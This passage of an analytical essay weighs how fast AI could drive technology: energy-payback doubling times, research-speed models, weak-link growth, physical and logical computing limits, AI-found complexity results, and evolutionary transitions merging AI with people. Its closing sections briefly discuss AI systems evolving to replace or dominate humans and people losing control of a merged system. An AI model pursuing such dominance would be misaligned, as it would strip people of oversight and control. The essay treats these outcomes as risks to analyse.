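| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The choice of payload changes the answer by a factor of nearly 17 million. This hardly matters for the Fermi paradox, since even 11,400 years is very short compared with the lifetime of a galaxy, but it matters a great deal to someone planning for this century. Epoch AI summarises the paper as showing that humanity could launch the project within decades, but those decades are the time needed to dismantle Mercury once the machines exist. The paper allows millennia for inventing them. Cotra's claim is about the time needed for invention, and the analysis includes no estimate of that under any assumption about AI.

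### Solar power built by robots

Epoch AI could think of only one public analysis that added explicit assumptions about AI, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system in *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. Binder assumes an economy in which robots and computers have replaced human labour and asks how fast its energy supply could double.

The key quantity is the energy payback time, the time a system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if energy were the only constraint and all of it went into new panels, the supply could grow by at most a tenth per day, doubling about once a week. In general, the shortest doubling time is about 0.69 times the payback time.

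Today's large silicon installations take about a year to pay back their energy, mostly because builders make them to last for 25 years. Binder's panels have to last for one. They are plastic films weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night, and power lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. The payback time of the whole system is about ten days. Further costs then lengthen the doubling time:

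| What the estimate includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make and install the equipment | 7 days |
| The same, plus the factories that make it | 13 days |
| The same, plus the time needed for processing and building | 16 days |

Slow transport affects the doubling time less than one might expect. Binder tried four versions of the system, with and without storage and long power lines, and allowed delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain. The doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

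Nobody yet makes the layered perovskite cells at commercial scale, and researchers have run the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out once the system reached around 100 terawatts, five to six times the world's present power supply, although seawater holds more iodine and other cell designs might avoid caesium. Something other than energy payback would soon limit growth, because a system as large as the present supply, doubling every 16 days, would cover all the land on Earth in under five months.

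The most important qualification is that other industries also limit growth. In Binder's model of present-day industry, with robots in place of workers, output could double in about seven months at best. Free energy would shorten this only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder suspects that robots and chips, which have long supply chains, could be slower to multiply than energy or bulk materials. The analysis makes a good case that energy need not hold a robot economy back for long. But it assumes "decades of engineering advances", and Cotra's critics dispute how fast AI could produce them.

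### The case for a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate the speed of research as a whole. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In March 2025, they estimated that AI models were becoming ten times cheaper to run each year and that the amount of hardware for running them was growing 2.5-fold a year, so AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year. Once AI effort matches the human total, the combined effort will grow at roughly the AI rate.

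Making a century of progress in a decade would take much more than ten times the usual research effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Using a standard growth model that includes both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, but AI research effort still increases fivefold a year after matching the human total. Over ten years, that is a ten-million-fold increase, enough in the model for more than three centuries of progress. They then raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, which is still a thousand times smaller than the projected increase.

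Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Nanotechnology and self-copying probes are possible in theory, and people would surely work them out given another 500 years, so AI that works 100 times faster could do it in about five. Dickens allows that it might take longer, because some work can't be done in parallel, or less time, because the AI would also be cleverer and 500 years is a generous estimate.

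A commenter called titotal replied that this future isn't especially weird, because it only assumes that AI will soon deliver every technology anyone has already proposed. A world with immensely powerful pocket computers in which no astronaut had gone beyond the Moon would have baffled someone in 1965. The objection is compatible with fast progress, but it suggests that such progress might produce different technologies, and that a large total of research effort is poor evidence about any particular machine on the list.

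### Weak links and the last invention

The case for slower change starts with the point that thinking is only one part of inventing. Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute uses this point against Good's "last invention" argument in *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, an essay published in Arab News. He accepts that future AI may produce genuinely new solutions but raises three objections.

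A process that depends on several steps is limited by its weakest one. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal failed in the cold, even though its engines were excellent. An AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but the drug would still have to pass clinical trials and be manufactured in quantity before it could help patients. As AI takes over the early steps, people move to the ones that remain.

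Frey also argues that AGI would have to beat people who are using AGI, which is harder than beating people alone. The evidence comes from Go, where in 2023, years after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, an amateur reliably defeated top programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their training. This supports Frey's argument less than it seems to, because researchers had found the weakness by training another program to search for it. Cotra notes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that in chess, by contrast, a person paired with a program now contributes nothing, because the person can do no better than accept every move it suggests. Cotra calls this stage "supremacy" and expects AI research to reach it before the physical industries that supply AI do.

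The remaining objection is about know-how that nobody has written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories to learn the routines, tooling and daily problem-solving that blueprints did not contain. Frey doubts that cameras and sensors could collect such knowledge, partly because workers might not cooperate and European privacy law stands in the way. That would slow AI that has to learn from human workers. Robots that ran their own factories could develop their own routines, as Ford's workers did, but they would need time on the shop floor.

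Frey's objections are strong against AGI, which would leave people plenty to do. Against Good's ultraintelligent machine, they have to rest on the need for trials, factories and permission, because Good assumes that people would have no lasting advantage in judgement.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the weak-link idea into a growth model. Production requires many tasks, and a surplus of one makes up only poorly for a shortage of another. A simple case of their formula with ten tasks is

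1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀

where Y is total output and Y₁ to Y₁₀ are the outputs of the tasks. If each task has an output of 10, the total is 1. Suppose machines then make five of the tasks unlimited while the other five stay as they were. The total only doubles. With nine unlimited tasks it rises tenfold, and only the last one removes the ceiling. An economy like this could automate nearly everything and still look fairly ordinary.

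Jones and Tonetti's model, fitted to American business since 1950, projects that growth will rise to only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. These dates deserve little trust. Jones and Tonetti label the draft preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in which years, a step they call heroic. Less than three weeks before the March draft appeared, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, took figures from the paper that put a detectable explosion some time after 2100. Such revisions don't change the shape of the curve, in which the large gains come late. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that the dangers may come early, because an attacker needs to break only one link in the chain.

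### How long experiments take

The two camps agree on more than their forecasts suggest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that human drug trials and high-energy physics will not speed up much. But they treat overall progress as an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could deliver a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. Jones and Tonetti treat the tasks in an economy as links in a chain, where the weakest links limit the whole. Both descriptions can be right, because an average suits a count of discoveries while the chain better describes Cotra's examples. A spacecraft needs its engine, shielding and fuel, and progress in number theory will not replace any of them.

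Dickens's figure of five years shows how much depends on experiments. Suppose that some share of research time goes on experiments that run at their present speed, and that everything else goes 100 times faster:

| Share of research time spent on experiments | Time needed for 500 years of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 5 years |
| 1% | 10 years |
| 10% | 55 years |
| 20% | 104 years |
| 50% | 253 years |

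Advocates of rapid change would argue that experiments need not take as long as they do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. It could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and run many tests at once. If this cut experiment time to a tenth, the 20 per cent case would fall from 104 years to 14. Five centuries of progress in 14 years would be extraordinarily fast, but nanotechnology would still arrive after Cotra's date if it needed most of that progress. Nobody has measured the share of nanotechnology research time that experiments take up, or estimated how far better planning could reduce it. Applying Epoch AI's method would require an attempt at both.

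### How fast machines could multiply

Robots could run the experiments, but they would have to be built first. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical growth will start later than the growth of AI and be slower at first. AI would begin by directing human workers, then run factories staffed by robots, and finally use nanotechnology. This order is hard to reconcile with a forecast that nanotechnology will arrive within a year or two, unless AI can develop it in existing laboratories.

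Cotra expects the AI systems that emerge from automated research to learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. Automating the production of chips, power plants and robots would then mainly require putting AI in enough places and giving it enough machines to operate. Building those machines would still take a lot of manufacturing. Going from a million robots to a billion requires ten doublings, or a decade at one doubling a year. Finishing in two years would require a doubling about every two and a half months. Binder's seven-month doubling time for present-day industry would give about six years. That is a best case, since it leaves out the time needed to get the first capable robots working.

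Shortages could also spread from one industry to others. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) argues that slow innovation in one sector holds back every sector that depends on it, and points to falling research productivity in agriculture and cancer as well as chips. Advocates of rapid change can reply that AI would move effort to wherever the shortage was worst. Redirecting effort works better for a shortage of ideas than for a shortage of copper or factory space.

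### Who has to adopt it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They divide the path of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review on Jotwell gives the example of a new language model as an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it as an innovation, and getting law firms to adopt that tool as diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates early use by individuals from the later adaptation of whole organisations, and stresses that a model's good scores don't show that a product is useful. Rules add to the delay. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* predicts that American drug approval will hold up new medicines for years and that conservation groups will block new energy projects, however quickly AI designs them.

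*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that slow early effects don't show that AI resembles past technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Cotra thinks they might speed up because the companies that matter most for AI's growth, which make AI, chips and chipmaking equipment, already automate whatever they can. In *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay adoption at these companies by more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. If a supplier refused to adopt AI, an AI company could buy it or build its own.

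So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals and law firms while Cotra is right about chip factories. Slow adoption is a strong objection to the idea that daily life will be unrecognisable a few years after AGI. It is a weaker objection to the claim that AI will develop nanotechnology, because a laboratory can build the first working device without any customers. The objection applies more to a Dyson swarm, because someone would have to agree to Mercury being dismantled for material.

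## Do physics and mathematics set an end point?

Time and money may overcome the slow experiments, scarce machines and reluctant customers that can delay a technology, but they cannot overcome a law of physics or a mathematical theorem. If these laws and theorems limit what any machine can do, they support predictions about AGI's successors that hold no matter who builds them or when. Genewein and colleagues list the best-known limits and conclude that even a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. But these limits are less restrictive than they look, because today's machines are very far from most of the physical ones and some of the mathematical ones are only assumptions.

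### Four limits from physics

No signal can travel faster than light, so in a processor that runs at 3 billion cycles a second, a signal can travel at most about 10 centimetres per cycle. If a computer were as large as the Earth, a signal would need at least 42 thousandths of a second to cross it, long enough for each processor to complete more than 100 million cycles. A signal would take nearly 17 minutes to cross a swarm of computers circling the Sun at the Earth's distance. A very large mind would have to do most of its thinking locally and send out the results, so it might resemble an organisation more than a single thinker. It would not necessarily be less capable, since human research fields already work with communication delays of weeks.

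The second limit concerns energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. To erase a bit, a computer forces a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy falls. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which requires heat of at least

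E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A human brain uses roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at that minimum.

Current hardware is far from this limit. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit calculations a second. Each calculation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules, nearly 250 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. A calculation erases many bits, but even at a thousand bits each, the chip would use nearly 250,000 times the minimum. Newer chips are more efficient, though not by enough to matter here. If efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, as computing power per dollar has over the long run, closing the 250,000-fold gap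 would take about 30 years.

The brain is also far from the limit. It has very roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each passes on one signal a second, each signal uses about 70 million times Landauer's minimum energy. So if more computation brings more intelligence, physics allows intelligence far above the human level, even on the same power as the brain.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer could avoid it by not erasing any. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, keeping enough information to run it backwards. Such a machine would have to run slowly to save energy, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips. Cooling a computer from room temperature to 3 kelvin would lower the limit a hundredfold, but on Earth the refrigerator would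 use up the energy saved.

Bremermann's limit, proposed by Hans Bremermann in 1962, is a maximum speed of computation for a given mass. According to quantum mechanics, the more energy a system has, the faster it can change from one distinguishable state to another. If all of a computer's mass counts as energy, through E = mc², the maximum is mc²/h, where h is Planck's constant. That is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram. If computing power per kilogram grew 1.5-fold a year from the level of an H100, it would reach this limit in about 200 years. The hardware trend has lasted six decades, and by this calculation it can't last another 250 years. It will probably end much sooner, for other reasons.

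The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981, limits memory by capping the information a region can hold, based on its radius and the energy inside it. For one kilogram in a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, the cap is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. Storing one bit on every atom of a kilogram of carbon, which is already far beyond present engineering, would give only 5 × 10^25 bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, so it does not limit chip design in practice.

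### What logic rules out

The limits from logic do not depend on hardware. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write another program, D, that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if H predicted that it would run forever, and run forever if H predicted that it would stop. H would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

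Kurt Gödel had proved a related result five years earlier. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from those axioms. A superintelligence could add axioms, but the larger set would also leave some statements neither provable nor refutable.

These theorems concern methods that work in every case. Programmers already use software that proves that particular programs will stop, and Turing's theorem places no obvious cap on how good such software can become. The theorems also give people no known advantage over machines, because nobody has shown that human mathematicians can do what Turing and Gödel proved impossible for programs. They have little practical effect on AI, although Turing's result helps explain why nobody could run AIXI, the idealised agent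 with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, on a real computer.

### Perfect chess and superhuman chess

Many problems that a computer can solve in principle would take far too long in practice. Complexity theory studies how the work grows with the size of the problem. Chess is an example of how much computers can still achieve within such limits.

Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions. A computer that worked out the best move in every one, erasing just one bit per position, would need about 1.4 × 10^24 joules at Landauer's minimum. That is more than 2,000 years of the world's present energy consumption, and a real program would erase thousands of bits per position. The program could skip some positions, as researchers did when they solved draughts in 2007, but nobody knows how to skip nearly enough. Perfect chess is therefore out of reach for any machine we could build soon. Yet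 a phone can run a program that beats the world champion, because winning only requires better moves than the opponent's.

Genewein and colleagues likewise note that complexity limits in general often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods can do well with far less computing. A standard example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of clauses about variables that are each true or false. Each clause gives required values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its required value. The task is to find out whether any setting of the variables satisfies every clause. Nobody has a method that is fast on all such puzzles, but according to lecture notes from MIT, programs often solve practical ones very efficiently. Some practical puzzles are still too hard for these programs.

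But approximation doesn't always help. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that, if an unproved but plausible assumption holds, it takes nearly exponential time in the worst case even to tell a fully satisfiable puzzle from one in which some fixed share of the clauses must fail. A superintelligence might meet puzzles like this, and being clever would not be enough to solve them. How often they would matter to it is an empirical question.

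### The fall of an assumed limit

Trying every setting of a 3-SAT puzzle with n variables takes 2^n steps. With 310 variables, that is more steps than a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit, could complete in the age of the universe. Better methods have cut the number of steps to about 1.31^n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that no method can reduce the base of this exponential below some fixed number greater than 1.

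Researchers treated the hypothesis as a working limit for a quarter of a century. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assumed it. But some doubted it. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams had long been openly sceptical, and said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he felt vindicated when it was refuted.

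Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a refutation on 16 October 2026 and that the company published it on 26 October with a computer-checked proof. Within hours, Anthropic published its own refutation, which its model had also found on 16 October. On 25 October, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) had asked on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, when it is plausible that a result is optimal. By 28 October, the blog had a post called "The Exponential Time Refutation".

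Both algorithms count the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle in a number of steps that grows as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

where the O stands for a constant factor. For large n, the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, so the base has no floor above 1. The improvement is very slow to appear. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, use a slightly simpler formula, n/√log n, for puzzles whose clauses grow in proportion to their variables. Leaving out the constant and using logarithms to base 2, the exponent is divided by only 4.5 at a million variables and by 6.3 at a trillion. They also extend the saving to any computation by a nondeterministic Turing machine, an idealised computer that can guess and always guesses right.

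The constants make the algorithms useless in practice, and neither company meant anyone to run them. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated that Anthropic's method for counting the solutions of puzzles with one clause per variable would overtake the best existing ones at about 2^33858 clauses. Majdoddin's improvements lowered this to 2^420, but the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms, so nobody could write down a puzzle that large.

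Most of the limits that researchers had derived from ETH also survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues rebuild them on the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It allows the exponent in the running time to grow more slowly than the length of the puzzle, but not as slowly as the length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. One example is the travelling salesman problem on a flat map, where the task is to find the shortest tour of n cities. ETH ruled out methods whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, while the older hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, or n to any other fixed power below one half. Brunner and colleagues also list weaker assumptions to fall back on if this one fails too.

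A forecaster who relied on ETH in September 2026 would have been wrong about the mathematics but right about nearly everything a computer could do that year. This is reassuring for anyone who uses assumed limits in practice, but the next refutation might come with an algorithm that people can run.

### Limits that AI has proved

The best-known open question in this field is P versus NP. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP, and a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything else in NP, including finding reasonably short proofs of theorems. Most researchers think P and NP differ, but nobody has proved this. The refutation of ETH did not settle the question, because the new algorithms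 still take far more steps than any fixed power of n.

AI has also proved limits that had previously been assumed. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs on 23 November 2026 of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products that differs from the determinant only in its plus and minus signs. For a 13 × 13 matrix, each sum can have more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians have a shortcut for the determinant, but the new proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the matrix's size.

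This theorem does not rule out fast approximation when the matrix has no negative numbers. In 2004 Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda published a reasonably fast randomized method that approximates the permanent of such a matrix as closely as anyone likes.

Another result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in AI models. The textbook method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI put forward a proof in November that the best possible exponent is 2.25. For n = 10,000, ignoring constants, that exponent would reduce the number of operations from a trillion to a billion. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims instead that the best exponent is 2, the lowest conceivable value. Many researchers had expected it to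 come down to 2, so if OpenAI is right, the limit is tighter than they assumed. That limit applies to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, so AI systems could still improve by using approximate arithmetic or needing fewer multiplications.

Proofs of this kind are still scarce for general computation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes a result that Williams and Or Zamir noticed in the matrix paper. By their analysis, the proof implies that any general circuit that checks n items for duplicates needs at least about n(log n)^a logic gates, for some positive constant a. Other specialists have yet to confirm this, and the computer check of the matrix paper did not fully cover it. For comparable problems, half a century of work had produced only bounds proportional to n. Showing by this route that P and NP differ would require a bound that grows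 faster than n², n³ and every other fixed power of n. Still, Root.cz reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote after the November results that a proof might not be far off.

### Technological maturity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a possible end point for technology as a whole, called technological maturity, at which a civilisation has developed nearly every capability that physics allows. In the essay *The Future of Humanity*, he conjectures that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

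The conjecture is appealing because a missed discovery stays available. If one generation overlooks a way to make better batteries, the chemistry will be the same for the next, and someone will have a reason to look again. The order of inventions may depend on wars, budgets and chance, but given enough time, these accidents should matter less and less.

Bostrom points out two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it, or people might keep developing technology forever and still never build a particular thing. The conjecture also depends heavily on the condition that development doesn't stop, which extinction or a lasting worldwide ban would violate. It is hard to test because it gives no date, so a capability missing after ten thousand years might still arrive later. Anyone defending the conjecture could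 also call a capability that never arrived unimportant.

### Is the far end easier to predict than the path?

If the conjecture is right, forecasters may know more about the distant future of technology than about the next few decades. Energy is the clearest example. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, some 19 trillion times the power the world uses now, and no invention could raise solar power in this solar system above that limit. The date when energy use would reach it is harder to predict because it depends on the rate of growth. At 3 per cent a year, it would take about 1,000 years, but only 26 if energy use doubled every seven months, the best case in Binder's model of present-day industry run by robots.

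History also offers some support, because people have correctly calculated the limits of technologies before anyone knew how to approach them. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of any engine that runs on heat. He could not have described the steam turbines, diesel engines and jet engines that engineers have since invented, but none of them exceeds that maximum. In 1948 Claude Shannon calculated how much information a noisy channel can carry without errors, but gave no practical way to achieve it. Engineers came very close 45 years later, in 1993, with a method called turbo codes.

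In many other cases the limit is a poor guide because nobody has much reason to approach it. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, although physics permits far higher speeds, because passengers won't pay for the extra fuel. People can also be wrong about the limit itself, as researchers who expected an exponent of 2 for matrix multiplication were if OpenAI's exponent of 2.25 is right.

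So the claim holds best for quantities with a proved maximum that people badly want to reach. It is much weaker as a claim about what a mature civilisation would build or how its members would live, because a huge variety of societies could exist within the same limit on energy or memory.

### Why the limits do not settle whether ageing is curable

Most people who wonder about superintelligence want to know whether it could do particular things. Genewein and colleagues give the examples of curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, and restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. They argue that it is hard to tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could do any of these.

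Landauer's and Bremermann's limits, for example, leave room for brain simulation, since a brain already does its computing on 20 watts. But nobody knows how much detail a simulation would need, or whether any instrument could record that detail from a living person. Reviving an extinct species may be harder, because if no usable DNA or other record of it survives, even a perfect engineer could only guess at what to rebuild.

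Ageing is harder to judge. The second law of thermodynamics does not make decay inevitable, because it applies to closed systems, and a body takes in food and gives off heat. The hydra, a small freshwater animal, shows few signs of ageing in the laboratory, so physics evidently allows an animal to maintain itself for a very long time. The hydra does this by continually replacing its cells, including its nerve cells. Doing the same in a human brain might destroy memories. Whether another method could preserve them depends on details of human biology that these limits do not cover.

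## Could the successor be something other than a stronger AI?

Physics allows successors that are not just smarter machines, and writers have proposed several since the 1960s. Some proposals extend intelligence, and others change who or what has it. In a very few, something other than intelligence becomes the most important resource.

### Machine evolution and a thinking universe

In a 1964 BBC television programme, Arthur C. Clarke predicted that computers would start to think within about a generation and would eventually out-think their makers. He suspected that biological evolution was nearly over and that mechanical evolution, thousands of times faster, was just beginning. He argued that something could supersede modern humans, just as they had superseded the Neanderthals.

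"Mechanical evolution" is another name for recursive improvement if engineers or AI systems design each new generation of machines. It would be evolution in the biological sense only if machines copied themselves, the copies varied, and some varieties left more copies than others. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI that evolves in the biological sense may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Such evolution could be fast, according to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, because AI systems, unlike animals, could pass on abilities they had learned and improve themselves by design instead of relying on chance mutations.

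The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes a longer sequence in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to what carries information: matter, DNA, brains, technology, a merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally the universe itself. Each epoch builds on the one before and follows it more quickly. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from the Earth and turns ordinary matter into computers. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* applies a similar idea of leaps to the much shorter history of the human genus.

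Kurzweil's evidence includes graphs on which the gaps between major milestones shrink steadily towards the present. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, warns about how Kurzweil selected the data, a criticism he takes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. People remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so a list of milestones can cluster near the present even if change has not accelerated.

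### A society inside a computer

Hutter's own proposal is the society of digital minds living in a world of pure computation. He asks whether anyone would notice its intelligence growing, and finds that this depends on how the inhabitants use extra computing power:

- If they speed up minds and surroundings equally, life inside feels the same as before.
- If they add inhabitants, each one is only as clever as before. The society may invent more per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent it is.
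- If they speed up only the minds, each inhabitant can think longer about each observation and should decide better. There may be a limit to how much thinking can extract from a fixed amount of information.

Outside observers could at first record events and replay them slowly, but they would fall further behind until their recording equipment could not cope. The inhabitants would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. From outside, an advanced society might therefore look more like an odd physical process than a civilisation.

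Hutter expects the inhabitants to compete for computing power, so that those who want it most and use it best spread at the expense of the rest. Over time they would resemble AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. Near that maximum they could differ only in speed and in the information they have, so computing power would matter more than cleverness. Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the maximum but cannot rule it out.

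He calls these predictions speculative. Researchers can study AIXI mathematically, but they have answered only a few questions about how such agents would behave, and a real society of them would have limited computing power. He also thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed, even with better algorithms. This claim is easier to compare with experience, and it fits poorly with the past decade's rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency, though those gains may run out.

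### When separate units become one

Other proposals draw on biology. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described several major transitions in the history of life. In most of them, things that had reproduced independently became able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, simple cells merged into complex ones, and single cells formed animals and plants. If this happened again, the successor to AGI might be a new kind of individual with AI systems as its parts.

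West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a new individual. The members must depend on one another to reproduce, and there must be very little conflict between them. Many cooperative groups fail:

| Group | Mutual dependence | Negligible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybees | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
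| Humans | No | No |

The last row is a difficulty for the original theory because Maynard Smith and Szathmáry included the origin of human societies, with language, in their list. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports that critics singled out this entry because people never merged into a larger individual.

Groups of AI agents might do well on the second condition. Hamilton's rule, a standard result in evolutionary biology, predicts that a costly act of help will spread if

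rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient and r is their genetic relatedness. For identical copies r is 1, so helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. West and colleagues find that, within a species, new individuals have formed only where offspring stay with their parents and relatedness is very high. Copies of one AI model are at least as alike as that. But the rule would apply to them only if helpful behaviour affected which agents got copied, and at present a company makes that choice for its own reasons.

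Today's agents fail the first condition, because anyone with the model can run a single agent without its team. That would change if operators copied only whole teams and agents came to depend on their teammates. Hanson's *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about a society of emulated human brains, predicts that employers will usually copy teams together. Those emulated workers would be closer to forming a new individual than today's agents are.

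The computer scientist Valentin Turchin's idea of a metasystem transition, in which several similar systems come under a new level of control, provides a looser test. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), he argued that the control of movement produced simple responses to stimuli, further levels of control produced reflexes, learning and human thought, and the control of thought produced culture. In a 1989 manifesto, Turchin and Cliff Joslyn expected people to merge into "super-beings" through direct links between their nervous systems. A group of AI agents with a coordinator already meets Turchin's definition, but so does an ordinary company with a manager, which makes the definition little help in identifying a successor to AGI.

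### People and AI as one organism

The new individual could also include people. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that this would require no change to human genes. If law or custom gave every child a copy of the parents' AI, including what it had learned from them, families would pass on the person and the AI together, and natural selection could then act on the pair.

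Rainey supports the argument with an experiment in which his colleagues mixed a red and a green strain of bacteria in 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded half the mixtures and started two new ones from each of the rest. When they kept the most evenly balanced mixtures, both strains survived for 35 rounds. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain took over every time. This is good evidence that an outside rule can keep two unlike partners together, but the experimenters enforced the rule throughout. Rainey relies on separate theoretical work for the claim that a partnership could later sustain itself. The 35 rounds took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations would take about a thousand years.

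Companies might evolve faster if AI made them easier to copy. They already vary and compete, but they seldom produce offspring that resemble them, because training new staff and transferring a company's structure is expensive. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) suggests that AI systems could store a company's routines and knowledge. The company's owners could then copy the system to a new site and hire people to work with it. Schönfeldt develops this idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* and concludes that competition between such companies could trigger an evolutionary transition. The analysis is theoretical and preliminary.

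Rainey warns that the people who started the merger might not control the result. Mitochondria, which supply energy to complex cells, descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Humans could end up in a similar position. Szathmáry, in the HUN-REN release, fears that evolving AI will "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement would differ from Rainey's outcome because humans and AI would not merge, and it would not meet the two conditions of West and colleagues.

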